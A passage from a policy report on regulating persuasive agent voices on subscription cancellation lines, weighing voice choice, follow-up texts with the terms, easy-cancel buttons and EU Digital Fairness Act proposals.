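Letting customers choose the voice could backfire, however. Dubiel and colleagues suspect that people follow a voice they like without much thought. If so, a customer's favourite voice might also be the one that persuades her most. Their data don't show whether this is true, because the people who rated the voices weren't the ones who chose the meals. An experimenter could test it by asking people to rank several voices, then randomly assigning them their favourite or least favourite to present an offer. Few callers to a cancellation line would bother with voice settings anyway, and the company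 would still decide which voices to include.

They also propose encouraging people to reconsider their decisions. After a caller agrees to stay, the company could text her the price, the next payment date and a link to cancel, so that she sees the terms without hearing the voice. In the shopping experiment, some people gave up their book after learning that it was sponsored, but most kept it, which suggests that a second look changes a few minds. Extra confirmation steps can themselves become a dark pattern if they delay customers who want to cancel, so the company should send the message only after a customer has decided to stay.

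Customers who can cancel a subscription with a button don't need to hear an agent's voice. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends designing subscription services with an easy cancellation facility, and Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal includes an "off switch" for subscriptions. Requiring an easy way to cancel would probably protect more people than a rule about tone, and it is much easier to enforce. It would do less for people who depend on the telephone because they can't easily use a website or an app.

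All of these measures except equal delivery rely on customers to do something, such as adjust a setting, read a message or find a button. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues that the Commission's proposal leaves users with too much of the responsibility for dealing with manipulation.

Regulators could shift more of the work to companies by requiring them to keep the results of their voice tests and to measure whether callers understand the terms as well as whether they stay subscribed. An authority could then see whether callers who stayed knew the price and how to cancel. The drawback is that a company might stop testing its voices to avoid creating evidence, though it would then lose the most efficient way to find a voice that keeps people subscribed.
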